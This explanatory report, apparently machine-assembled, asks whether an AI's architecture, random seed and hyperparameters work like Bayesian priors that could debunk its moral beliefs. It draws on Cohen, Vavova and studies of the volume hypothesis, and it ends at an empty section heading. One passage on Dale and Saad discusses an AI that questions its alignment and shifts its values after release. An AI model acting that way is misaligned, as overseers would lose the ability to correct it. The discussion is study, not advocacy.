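# Architecture and Inductive Bias as Priors: Do They Debunk an AI's Moral Beliefs?

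## Why might the way an AI was built cast doubt on its moral beliefs?

A debunking argument holds that a belief deserves less confidence because of how it came about. Philosophers have made such arguments about religion, politics and, especially over the last two decades, morality, where they usually cite the influence of natural selection. An AI's moral beliefs may also depend on how the AI was built. Two language models can train on the same text for the same goal and still differ, because engineers gave one of them more layers or because a random number generator started from a different value. If the two then give different answers to a moral question, neither answer is based on text that the other model lacked, which raises the question of whether either model should be less sure of its answer.

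The political philosopher G. A. Cohen described the human version of this problem in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the first of his Gifford Lectures. In 1961 Cohen could do graduate work in philosophy at either Harvard, where W. V. O. Quine taught, or Oxford. He chose Oxford because Europe seemed more exciting than Massachusetts. There he learned to distinguish analytic truths, which are true by the meanings of their words ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which are true for some more substantial reason. In his second year he read Quine's attack on the distinction, worked hard at the arguments and decided that they were bad. Yet most philosophers of his generation who studied at Harvard reject the distinction, and Cohen could not believe that this was an accident. He concluded that, "in some sense of 'because' and in some sense of 'Oxford'", he accepted the distinction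 because he studied at Oxford, although having studied there is no reason to think it sound.

Cohen thought he had reasons for his belief, but he worried about how they compared with the reasons for the rival view. Students at each university found the local arguments more impressive because personal contact gave those arguments added force, and he had no ground for thinking Oxford the better place to form beliefs. He contrasted himself with someone who learned in childhood that the earth is round and knows that other parents would have taught him that it is flat, but who need not worry because his grounds for believing it is round are overwhelming. Cohen's principle was that a person lacks good reason to believe p rather than a rival claim q if she cannot justifiably believe that her grounds for p are better than the other side's grounds for q. This principle seems to imply that a great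 many thoughtful people are irrational in their religious and political beliefs, and Cohen himself was unsure whether the argument was sound.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence on a person's belief that p as one that (a) has influenced the belief and (b) does not bear on the truth of p. Much of what follows relies on this definition. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. For example, being born in San Francisco may have influenced Elise's views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are true, but it does bear on the truth of a belief about where she was born. The definition does not require that the person would have believed otherwise without the influence, because in some cases the person would never have existed without it. This may well be true of AI models, since a network with twice as many layers is arguably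 a different model rather than the same model in other circumstances.

Vavova separates the question of which influences on a belief are irrelevant from the question of which are a problem, because almost every belief has some irrelevant influence behind it, and a rule that rejected all such beliefs would leave us with hardly any. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, gives a harmless example. A parent promises a child an expensive toy for learning how the litmus test works, and the child comes to believe that vinegar turns litmus red. The toy helped to cause the belief and has no bearing on the chemistry, yet nobody would tell the child to doubt it. A belief induced by a skilled hypnotist, however, does call for doubt. Yarandi also describes "gray cases" between these two. In one, a historian of medicine who is the apolitical daughter of a prominent communist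 concludes from newly found documents that the Soviets contained an outbreak of plague. Her upbringing may have influenced her reading, which gives her a reason to recheck the documents, though perhaps not enough reason to drop the conclusion.

Some philosophers deny that a belief's origins ever matter. On Ronald Dworkin's view, if Cohen has good reasons for his belief, he can count himself lucky that his education inclined him towards what the evidence supports. Vavova replies with the example of a person who learns that hypnosis made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. She ought to lose confidence, because the hypnosis is evidence that she may be mistaken, even though it is not evidence about Maine. On this account, an irrelevant influence is a problem to the extent that it gives the believer good reason, independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it, to think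 she is mistaken.

Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard were equally good at training philosophers, and his years at Oxford did not change his mind. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, one of the two schools has been producing students who are wrong about it, and it could be his. If Quine had been hugely charismatic and Ayer, his counterpart at Oxford, a bore, Harvard students would have been more likely to follow their teacher uncritically. Cohen would then have had a reason to prefer his own training that was independent of his view of the distinction, and he could have kept that view.

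### Priors, biases and set-ups

Carrying Cohen's problem over to machines takes some vocabulary, first from probability. Bayesians represent a belief as a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how confident a reasoner is. A prior is the credence that a reasoner starts from before taking in the evidence at issue. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Conditionalization is the rule that the new credence in a hypothesis should equal the old credence conditional on the evidence learned. Bayes's theorem, which Metcalf (2022), in *Bayesianism*, explains for beginners, gives the number:

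P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose Ann is in a windowless room and has a credence of 0.3 that it is raining when a colleague walks in with a wet umbrella. She thinks the probability of a wet umbrella is 0.9 if it is raining and 0.1 if it is not. The overall probability of the umbrella is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so her credence in rain rises to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79. Ben sees the same umbrella and agrees with Ann about both likelihoods, but because he started at 0.1, he ends at 0.5, even though both of them calculated correctly.

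A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the error on one batch of examples after another. The training objective defines the error. For a language model in its first phase of training, the error is how badly the model predicts the next piece of text.

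Before training begins, engineers choose an architecture, hyperparameters, a random seed and a training order. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's parts. For example, one image classifier may scan a picture in small patches, while another relates every region to every other from the start. A hyperparameter is a number that the engineers set and training does not adjust, such as the learning rate, which governs the size of each training step. The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator. Among other things, it determines the parameters' initial values, so the same network starts with different values under seed 41 than under seed 42. Training order is the order in which the examples are presented, so one model may be trained on fables before court judgments and another on fables after them. This report calls these four choices the set-up, which does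 not include the training data or the objective. A run is one complete training under one set-up.

Examples alone never determine what a learner should conclude about the next case. After 2, 4, 8, one learner may expect 16, because each number doubles the last, and another may expect 14, because the gaps grow by two. Both rules fit all three numbers. A learning system's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over another when both fit the training data, and every part of the set-up can contribute to it. An inductive bias resembles a prior at least in that it shapes the conclusion without coming from the data.

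### Two models and a white lie

Suppose engineers train two language models, A and B, on the same data with the same objective, and change only one thing in the set-up, perhaps the learning rate or just the random seed. A ends up with a credence of 0.8 that it is wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings, while B ends up with a credence of 0.2.

People disagree about this proposition. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic notes that many humans think it is fine to tell someone you love a gift you dislike, but it asks Claude not to tell even lies of that kind. Its reasoning is based partly on the special position of an AI that talks with a great many people, so the rule does not imply that the humans are wrong. The rule is also a decision about what to train a model towards, whereas A and B had the same target.

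If A and B were Bayesians who agreed on every likelihood, their disagreement would have to come from their priors, and those priors would have to be far apart. A's odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of the proposition and B's are 4 to 1 against, so their odds differ by a factor of sixteen. Evidence that multiplies both sets of odds by the same amount doesn't change that factor, so their prior odds would have differed by sixteen too. For instance, if the data favoured the proposition by 4 to 1, A would have started with a probability of 0.5 and B with about 0.06.

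A difference in data would be easier to handle. Suppose a third model, C, had read thousands of letters in which people describe finding out that a friend had lied to them out of kindness, and A had read none. Those letters might be evidence, since they report what such lies do to people and what people who have lived through them think. We could show them to A. Data can mislead, as a corpus of propaganda would, but we can inspect a corpus and argue about what it supports. The difference between A and B includes no such material. A learning rate of 0.0003 rather than 0.0001 doesn't seem to be evidence for any moral claim, and nobody would cite it as a reason for or against telling a friend the truth. In the same Gifford lecture, Cohen imagined identical twins, separated at birth, one of whom grew up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. A and B are the reverse case, because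 they share their training data and differ in how they were built.

So the set-up satisfies both halves of Vavova's definition, but her second question is still open. A learning rate can be evidence about reliability even though it is not evidence about lying. If B's was so high that training overshot and left B poor at everything, A would be like the Cohen who had a dull teacher, with an independent reason to prefer its own formation. Seeds rarely provide such a reason. Before training, no one has any reason to expect better moral judgment from seed 42 than from seed 41, and the two are more nearly equal than Oxford and Harvard were. Whether this parity should trouble A depends partly on whether the shared data allowed only one rational answer, and partly on whether a seed can distort a judgment in the relevant sense when, unlike a hypnotist, it doesn't aim at any particular answer.

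The worry arises even if B does not exist. Cohen held that a hypothetical twin with opposite convictions should be just as challenging as a real one, provided that the story about the twin is entirely plausible. An engineer who never trained B but had good reason to expect 0.2 from the other seed could challenge A in the same way. The philosopher Roger White has argued that irrelevant influences worry people only because they point to actual or possible disagreement. Vavova disagrees and gives a strong example. If a dictator has brainwashed everybody, there are no dissenters left, but the beliefs are no less suspect. By the same reasoning, agreement among all the models that anyone has trained would be poor reassurance if their set-ups shared a bias.

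### Debunking arguments in AI alignment

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, applied debunking arguments to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on an appropriate set of values. In an example they adapt from Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you have lost your justification for it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, human values lack justification in the same way, because they were shaped by natural selection, which does not track moral truth. If such an argument succeeds, engineers who align an AI with human values may give it values that lack justification too. An AI that first encounters such an argument after its release may also change its values in ways that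 nobody planned, whether or not the argument is sound.

Most of Dale and Saad's paper is about the origins of human values, but they turn to the AI's own values when they consider training a system to respond to debunking arguments. Such a system would be sensitive to facts about where its values came from, including the efforts of its makers. It would know that humans are products of natural selection, are imperfectly rational, and tend to influence one another in ways that do not track the truth. Dale and Saad think it might therefore question any attempt to align it, much as people sometimes turn against a religious or political upbringing. They would rather have AIs respond too little to debunking arguments than too much, because a mistaken change of values in a powerful system could be catastrophic, while overseers can make a missed change later.

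Their discussion hardly treats the set-up itself as a reason for doubt. It mentions inductive biases as something engineers would have to tune carefully for an AI to tell good debunking arguments from bad ones. It mentions architecture as one way to make the members of a proposed parliament of AIs think differently from one another, since the parliament would act only when a high proportion of them agreed. A's case is harder to fit into the evolutionary pattern than that of a model whose makers pushed it towards a value. We can examine the makers' motives, and we can examine the pressures that shaped human sympathy, but seed 42 has no motive behind it and nothing selected it.

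### Does a model have moral beliefs?

If we give A a credence of 0.8, we assume that a model can have something like moral credences, meaning internal states that come in degrees, respond to evidence and guide what the model says and does. Many philosophers would dispute this, and the usual tests of moral competence do not resolve the dispute. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They criticise existing evaluations for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments about curated scenarios. A model could pass such a test whether or not it has moral beliefs.

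Debunking also requires something for A or B to be wrong about. Dale and Saad point out that nobody tries to debunk etiquette, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are. They add that a view on which morality depends on attitudes may still be open to debunking. If moral truth is what people would accept after full reflection, A can still be wrong about what they would accept.

Suppose a sceptic grants only that models have stable dispositions to judge, so that A calls the kind lie wrong in 80 of 100 rewordings of the question and B does so in 20. Then it makes no sense to ask whether A is rational to stay at 0.8, since A has no belief to revise, but the people who consult A do have beliefs. If a woman decides, on A's advice, that it would be wrong to tell her brother she loved his novel, a random seed helped to produce her moral belief, and the seed has no bearing on whether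 that belief is true. She can ask about A what Cohen asked about Oxford, and so can the developer who has to choose which of the two models to release.

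## In what sense is an inductive bias a prior?

A learner without any inductive bias could memorise examples but could not generalise from them. Suppose three yes-or-no facts settle whether a kind lie is wrong: whether the listener asked for an honest opinion, whether she will act on the answer, and whether she is likely to find out. That makes eight possible cases, and 256 possible rules that give a verdict on every case. A learner that has seen the correct verdicts on six cases can exclude all but four rules, one for each possible pair of verdicts on the other two cases. For each unseen case, the lie is wrong under two of these rules and not wrong under the other two. So if the learner began by treating all 256 rules as equally probable, its probability that the lie is wrong in each unseen case is still 0.5, as it was before it saw any examples.

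If every rule is equally likely to be the true one, a cleverer method does not help. For example, a learner that copies the verdict of the most similar case it has seen averages one right answer out of two across the four remaining rules, the same as tossing a coin. Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems. To do better, a learner has to favour some rules before seeing the evidence, and those rules have to be closer to the truth than the rest. Every judgment about a case that the training data leave open depends on an inductive bias, so a debunker cannot object to A's view of white lies just because it depends on one. The debunker has to object to the particular bias, or to how A acquired it.

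*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) says that a neural network's inductive bias can come from its architecture, the optimization algorithm, and techniques such as weight decay and early stopping (ending training before the network fits the data as closely as it could). Some of these correspond exactly to a prior, at least in simple models, while others correspond only roughly.

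### Loss, weight decay and the learning rate

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, set out the correspondence in its strongest form. Let θ stand for a network's parameters, L(θ) for its loss, or total error, on the training data, and ρ(θ) for a prior over parameters. If training were perfectly Bayesian, the probability of ending at θ would be proportional to

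ρ(θ) × e^(−L(θ)).

The second factor is the likelihood. A language model's loss on a word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If it gives 0.5 to the first word of a two-word text and 0.25 to the second, its total loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, and e^(−2.08) is 0.125, the probability it gave the whole text. A and B have the same data and objective, so the likelihood is calculated the same way for both. The prior ρ comes from how engineers initialize the parameters and from anything they add to discourage certain values. The architecture has a less direct role, determining which function each setting of the parameters computes.

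Weight decay is the clearest case. Engineers add a penalty of (λ/2)θ² to the loss L(θ), which pulls each parameter towards zero unless the data pull it away. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) prior with mean zero and precision λ (one divided by the variance) has a density proportional to e^(−λθ²/2). Multiplying this by the likelihood, e^(−L(θ)), gives e^(−(L(θ) + λθ²/2)), which is greatest where the penalised loss is least. A network that reaches the minimum of its penalised loss has therefore found the parameters that a Bayesian with this prior would consider most probable given the data. A larger λ corresponds to a Bayesian who starts out more confident that the parameters are small.

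Training with weight decay matches only the peak of the Bayesian's final distribution. Conditionalization yields the whole distribution, which also represents how uncertain the Bayesian remains, and weight decay gives no information about that uncertainty.

A learning rate can act like a prior even when engineers add no penalty. Take a model with one parameter, which predicts that an output equals θ times an input, and suppose the outputs contain Gaussian noise with variance 1. Let S be the sum of the squared inputs, which grows with the amount of data, and let m be the value of θ that fits the data best. A Bayesian whose Gaussian prior has mean zero and precision λ arrives at the estimate

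θ = m × S / (S + λ),

which is the one-parameter case of a formula for linear models that *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) states. The prior holds the estimate back from m, and as S grows the data overcome it.

Gradient descent from zero is also held back, for a different reason. With learning rate η, each step covers a fraction ηS of the remaining distance to m. After t steps the fraction left is q = (1 − ηS)^t, so the estimate is m × (1 − q). Setting the two estimates equal and solving for λ gives

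λ = Sq / (1 − q).

So an engineer who stops after t steps gets the same answer as a Bayesian with this λ. With S at 10 and five steps, a learning rate of 0.02 corresponds to a λ of about 4.87. Halving the learning rate raises λ to about 14.4, which means a stronger prior.

The correspondence fails when the amount of data changes. The table compares gradient descent, always run for five steps at a learning rate of 0.02, with a Bayesian whose prior is fixed.

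| S | Share of the distance to m that gradient descent covers | λ that would give the same answer | Share that a Bayesian with λ fixed at 4.87 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.41 | 17% |
| 10 | 67% | 4.87 | 67% |
| 20 | 92% | 1.69 | 80% |

A reasoner who chose a prior before seeing the evidence would have the same λ in every row. The learning rate instead behaves like a prior that weakens as data accumulate, in addition to the usual way that more data reduce a prior's influence. λ varies with how much there is to learn from, not with whether the outputs favour a high or a low θ, because S depends only on the inputs. This will matter when we ask how far the comparison with priors can support a debunking argument.

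### What a random seed does

With enough training, q in the one-parameter model shrinks to zero and the starting point no longer matters. It still matters in large networks, because they have more parameters than the data can determine.

For example, suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a separate parameter and adds the results, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 1 and output 1. Any two parameters that add up to 1 fit this example perfectly. Gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount here, so it corrects their sum without changing their difference. If the parameters start at (0, 0), they end at (0.5, 0.5), and if they start at (0.6, −0.2), they end at (0.9, 0.1). Given new inputs of 1 and 0, the first model predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0.9. Further training on the same example would not change either prediction, because both models already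 have zero error on it.

Suppose the engineer draws the starting values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum and difference of two such draws are independent, and gradient descent changes the sum to 1 and leaves the difference unchanged. Over many seeds, the final parameters therefore have exactly the distribution that a Bayesian with this Gaussian prior would have after learning that the sum is 1. The Bayesian's prediction for the new case would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. A single run gives only one draw from that distribution, which isn't enough to tell how wide it is.

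Statisticians use the same idea, called "sample-then-optimise", to draw samples from a Bayesian posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that for linear models the method agrees with an exact formula for such samples. When the data are noisy, the method needs additions that ordinary training lacks. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) describes a version in which the optimizer uses freshly simulated noise and a penalty like weight decay, except that the penalty pulls the parameters towards a random draw from the prior instead of towards zero.

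If A and B differ only in their seeds, then to the extent that they behave like these linear models, they resemble two samples from the beliefs of one Bayesian rather than two people with different priors. That Bayesian would average over all the seeds, so if half of them ended like A and half like B, it would be at 0.5 on white lies rather than 0.8 or 0.2. Changing the architecture, however, can change the prior from which the samples come.

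It is also odd to say that either model has the prior. At initialization, A computes one arbitrary function. The distribution describes which functions other random seeds would have produced, so it is a property of the procedure that produced A, and A may not represent it at all.

Exact results of this kind depend on the model being linear in its parameters, and ordinary networks are not. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) extends the Bayesian reading to a single step of gradient descent by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its current parameters. The next parameters are then the most probable ones under a certain Bayesian model, but the paper calls that model questionable, and the approximation has to be recomputed at every step. For whole training runs of ordinary networks, the evidence is mostly experimental.

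### The prior over functions

Comparing architectures requires a prior over functions, because the same parameter value can have quite different effects in two networks. Let P(f) be the probability that a network computes the function f when its parameters are drawn at random, as they are at initialization. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured this prior for a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. If all of them were equally probable, even ten billion random draws would almost certainly not produce the same function twice.

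Some functions came up repeatedly. Extrapolating from their samples, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could describe their outputs briefly. Changing the distribution of the random parameters had very little effect on the overall pattern, so the pattern seems to come mainly from the architecture.

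They explained the finding with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, while a and b depend on the network and not on f. Each additional bit of description lowers the upper bound on a function's probability by the same factor. The bound implies that any strong bias will favour simple functions, but it does not prove that a network is biased.

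Mingard and colleagues gave a proof for one of the simplest networks, a perceptron that gives each input a weight and answers "yes" if the weights of the inputs that are present add up to more than zero. If the weights are as likely to be negative as positive, the number of cases to which the perceptron answers "yes" is equally likely to be anything from zero to one less than the total. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and considers every choice of signs. With two inputs, there are four cases and four choices of signs. Two positive weights give three "yes" answers, and two negative weights give none. One positive and one negative weight give two if the positive weight is larger in size and one if the negative weight is, so each count from zero to three occurs exactly once.

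If we apply the theorem to the three facts about lying and let "yes" mean that the lie is wrong, each count of "yes" answers from 0 to 7 has a probability of 1/8. Only one rule permits every lie, so it has a prior probability of 1/8, which is 32 times what it would have if all 256 rules were equally likely. The three rules that condemn a lie in exactly one case share their 1/8. This learner therefore favours a sweeping rule before it sees any verdicts. Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding layers of a common type strengthens this bias, at least in very wide networks. This shows how a choice about layers, which nobody makes on moral grounds, could shift the prior on a moral rule. It does not show that language models prefer sweeping moral rules, because a rule that is simple in terms of three binary inputs may not be simple in terms of a language model's internal representation of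 a situation.

A preference for simple functions helps only when the function to be learned is simple. The network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied generalized poorly when they trained it on complex targets, as the no-free-lunch argument would lead one to expect. We cannot determine by measuring networks whether simplicity is also a reason to believe a moral rule, because that is a question about rationality.

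### Does training follow the prior?

P(f) describes untrained networks, and SGD might add a bias so strong that the prior hardly matters by the end of training. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) was the first large test of this possibility. It compares two probabilities for each function that fits the training data. The Bayesian probability, P_B, is the chance of getting the function by drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that classify every training example correctly. This is conditionalization with P(f) as the prior and a likelihood of 1 for functions that fit the data and 0 for those that don't. P_SGD is the chance that SGD reaches the function from a random start.

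In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They counted two trained networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 further images, so about 1.3 × 10^30 functions fit the training data. They trained the network a million times and recorded how often training produced each function. Drawing random parameters until a network classified all 10,000 images correctly was infeasible, so they estimated P_B from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that approximates the distribution for a randomly initialized network. The match is exact only if the network is infinitely wide.

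The two probabilities agreed closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the probability in both cases, and their values of P_SGD and P_B typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar readings, and for several variants of SGD. Mingard and colleagues suggested that differences in volume might explain the agreement. If the parameter settings that compute one function fill a region many orders of magnitude larger than the region for another, a path downhill from a random start is far more likely to run into the larger region, even though it doesn't sample parameters at random.

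They described the effects of hyperparameters as second-order. When they increased the batch size (the number of examples behind each training step) from 32 to 512, the average error of one network rose from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and quadrupling the learning rate brought it back down to 2.14 per cent. These effects are second-order because almost all of the 10^30 functions remain out of reach whatever the settings. But they still matter to someone who relies on the network's answers, since the larger batch size more than doubled the error.

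The agreement was also much weaker when the data were noisy. With 20 per cent of the training labels randomized, the average error was 5.80 per cent for the Gaussian process and 13.4 per cent for the trained networks. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3 per cent of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3 per cent of the probability under training, so the trained networks mostly computed functions that had little Bayesian probability. This result may be the most relevant one for moral judgment, because text about morality contains many conflicting verdicts. If those conflicts act like random labels, the architecture's prior would be a poor guide to what a trained model concludes. They may not, since people's moral disagreements, unlike random labels, have patterns that a model could learn.

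Training and conditionalization differ even in the limit of very wide networks. A second approximation, the neural tangent kernel, describes gradient descent in infinitely wide networks with infinitely small steps. On the digits task its average error was 1.69 per cent, close to that of SGD and the Gaussian process. Yet it missed functions that made up about a third of the probability under SGD and almost a quarter under the Gaussian process. Methods with similar average accuracy can therefore assign different probabilities to individual functions.

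### The volume hypothesis and its tests

Chiang and colleagues gave the name "volume hypothesis" to the earlier idea that SGD generalizes well because solutions that generalize well fill most of the relevant parameter space. They tested it with a method they called Guess and Check, which uses no gradient descent and instead draws parameters at random until a network fits all the training examples. If these networks do as well on new examples as networks trained with SGD, the optimizer adds little to generalization. They reported that the two kinds of network performed similarly.

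Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from unusually large parameters. Large parameters produce large outputs, so the loss was already low once the network classified its training examples correctly, and training nearly stopped. With these starting values, in a task with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images, against 82.8 per cent for Guess and Check. With better starting values, SGD reached 96.3 per cent, while Guess and Check's accuracy stayed the same.

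Guess and Check's results stayed the same for a mathematical reason. In the networks that Peleg and Hein used, multiplying all the parameters of a layer by a positive number changes the size of the outputs but not which class has the highest output. Rescaling the starting parameters therefore leaves the prior over classifications, P(f), unchanged. Yet it changed SGD's results by almost 13 percentage points. So two models can have the same prior over functions, the same data and the same likelihood, and still generalize differently because of the scale of their starting parameters. The set-up therefore cannot matter only through its effect on P(f).

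Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalized better under SGD but not under Guess and Check, so they attributed the benefit of width to the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse under Guess and Check, and worse or no better under SGD, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. They could study at most 32 training examples because guessing takes exponentially more computation as the number of examples grows. They did not claim that depth is harmful when data are plentiful.

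*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion about width and the opposite one about depth. It is a mathematical analysis of matrix factorization, a simplified model of a network. The task is to recover a simply structured grid of numbers from a limited set of measurements, and the learner represents the grid as a product of several matrices. The size of the inner matrices corresponds to a network's width and the number of matrices to its depth.

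Their first theorem shows that as width grows, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing parameters once and ignoring the data. In the limit, the entries of a random product become independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the measured part of the grid provides no information about the rest. The learner who treated all 256 rules as equal had the same problem. A Bayesian with this prior would learn nothing about the unmeasured part, even under conditions where others had already proved that gradient descent succeeds. The useful bias must then come from the optimizer when it starts from small parameters.

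Alexander and colleagues proved the reverse for depth. A product of many random matrices is very likely to be close to a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. A deep model's prior is therefore already concentrated near rank-one matrices, and if the true matrix is also rank one, the chance that Guess and Check fails shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the depth. They point out that this theorem needs strong assumptions, including a linear model and a rescaling of the random matrices that the width theorem leaves out. The two theorems still refute any general claim that the bias comes from the architecture or that it comes from the optimizer, because even in this simple family of models the answer depends on the network's width and depth.

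Scherlis and Belrose instead started from a trained network and estimated the size of the surrounding region in which its behaviour stays nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they put the probability of landing in that region at random at about one in 10^360,000,000. They also trained an image classifier to fit its training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. This network ended up in a smaller region than a normally trained one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. That correlation supports the claim that good solutions occupy more space, but it does not establish that SGD reaches solutions in proportion to the space they occupy. Scherlis and Belrose also say that they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

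Scherlis and Belrose reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, on which training draws exact samples from the Bayesian's final distribution. The one-parameter model shows why. Suppose many runs start from values with variance 1, S is 20, the learning rate is 0.02, and each run takes five steps. Every run ends at q = 0.078 of its initial distance from m, so the final values have a variance of q², or about 0.006. A Bayesian with a prior of variance 1 would end with a variance of 1/21, or about 0.048, which is about eight times as large. The runs therefore agree with one another much more closely than the evidence warrants. Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker hypothesis, on which training reaches each broad low-loss region with a probability proportional to its volume but does not sample correctly within it. If they are right, agreement among several seeds would be an unreliable measure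 of how confident a Bayesian with the same prior should be.

By 2026 the results seemed to conflict. Guess and Check did badly in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but Yang and colleagues, using simulation techniques from molecular physics, found that typical well-fitting networks often generalized as well as networks trained by SGD, or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the negative results came from tiny training sets and the positive ones from large sets, so they studied sizes in between. They used networks in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so that volume can be measured by counting combinations of weights. There are still far too many combinations to list, so they estimated the counts with a random walk that steers away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. They ran several of these walks over overlapping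 ranges of accuracy, and the walks exchanged configurations.

The table gives SGD's lead over random sampling in test accuracy, in percentage points, as Pakman and colleagues measured it.

| Images and network | 30 training examples | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, basic network | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Digits, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Clothing, basic network | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
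| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Clothing, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's lead generally shrinks as the data grow. It falls sharply in every row between 30 and 300 examples. But between 300 and 600 it grows slightly in three of the six rows, and it is unclear from these figures whether it would eventually vanish or level off at a few points. The lead remains largest in the wider networks, which fits what Peleg and Hein found and what Alexander and colleagues proved.

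### How much belongs to the architecture?

In the small networks that these researchers studied, the architecture, rather than the optimizer, seems to rule out most of the functions that fit the data once there are a few hundred clean examples. It makes nearly all of them so improbable that neither SGD nor random sampling ever finds them. The optimizer then favours some of the remaining functions over others, which raised accuracy by about 7 to 12 points with 600 examples. No single percentage could describe how much each contributes, because the optimizer matters more when data are scarce or networks are wide, and probably when labels are noisy.

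The answer for large language models is unknown. They are trained on far more data than any network in these experiments, which on Pakman and colleagues' account should favour the architecture, but they are also very wide, and total data may be the wrong measure for a narrow question. A corpus of trillions of words might contain only a few thousand conflicting passages on whether to praise a friend's bad novel.

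The parts of a training set-up therefore differ in how closely they resemble a prior. The architecture comes closest, since it largely determines P(f). The strength of weight decay corresponds to the precision of a Gaussian prior over parameters. The learning rate or batch size can act like a prior, but one whose strength changes with the data. The scale of the initial parameters can change the outcome without changing P(f). A random seed is more like the chance result of a draw than like a prior. Training order has no counterpart in a prior, because conditionalizing on the same evidence gives the same result in any order.

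Almost all of these experiments measured average accuracy, but a debunker cares about a particular belief, and two equally accurate runs can disagree about a given case. On the digits task, Mingard and colleagues found that the probability of a wrong label varied greatly from image to image, so the runs would tend to agree about clear digits and disagree about a few ambiguous ones. If moral questions are similar, runs that differ only in their seeds would nearly all condemn torture for fun, and would be most likely to disagree about something like a white lie.

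## Do models trained on the same data in different ways reach different moral judgments?

Models trained on the same data give different answers to many individual questions, even when only the random seed differs. But most of the evidence concerns science quizzes, stereotypes or survey opinions. Studies of moral verdicts mostly compare finished models from different companies, which differ in much more than their set-up.

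How much we can learn about priors from a study depends on what the researchers varied, because architecture is much more like a prior than a seed or the training order is. Changing the training objective also changes the likelihood, and changing the data gives the models different evidence, so neither kind of study isolates the set-up.

### How often one model disagrees with itself

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give different verdicts on the same case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked four models whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. Asked three times with the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave the same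 verdict every time for 96.1 per cent of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 for 86.6 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 fell between them.

On average, two different models agreed on only 70.8 per cent of the posts, so randomness in how models choose words explains only part of their disagreement. How the researchers posed the question mattered almost as much as which model they used. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 per cent of verdicts, and retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 per cent. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him.

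A difference between our models A and B on a single prompt would therefore mean little. We would have to ask both about white lies in many wordings, and repeat each wording several times. We should also expect the answers to vary most where the case is unclear. When a model had found everyone or no one at fault, changes to the text changed its verdict about half the time, compared with 8.9 per cent when it had blamed the other party.

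### Changing the seed

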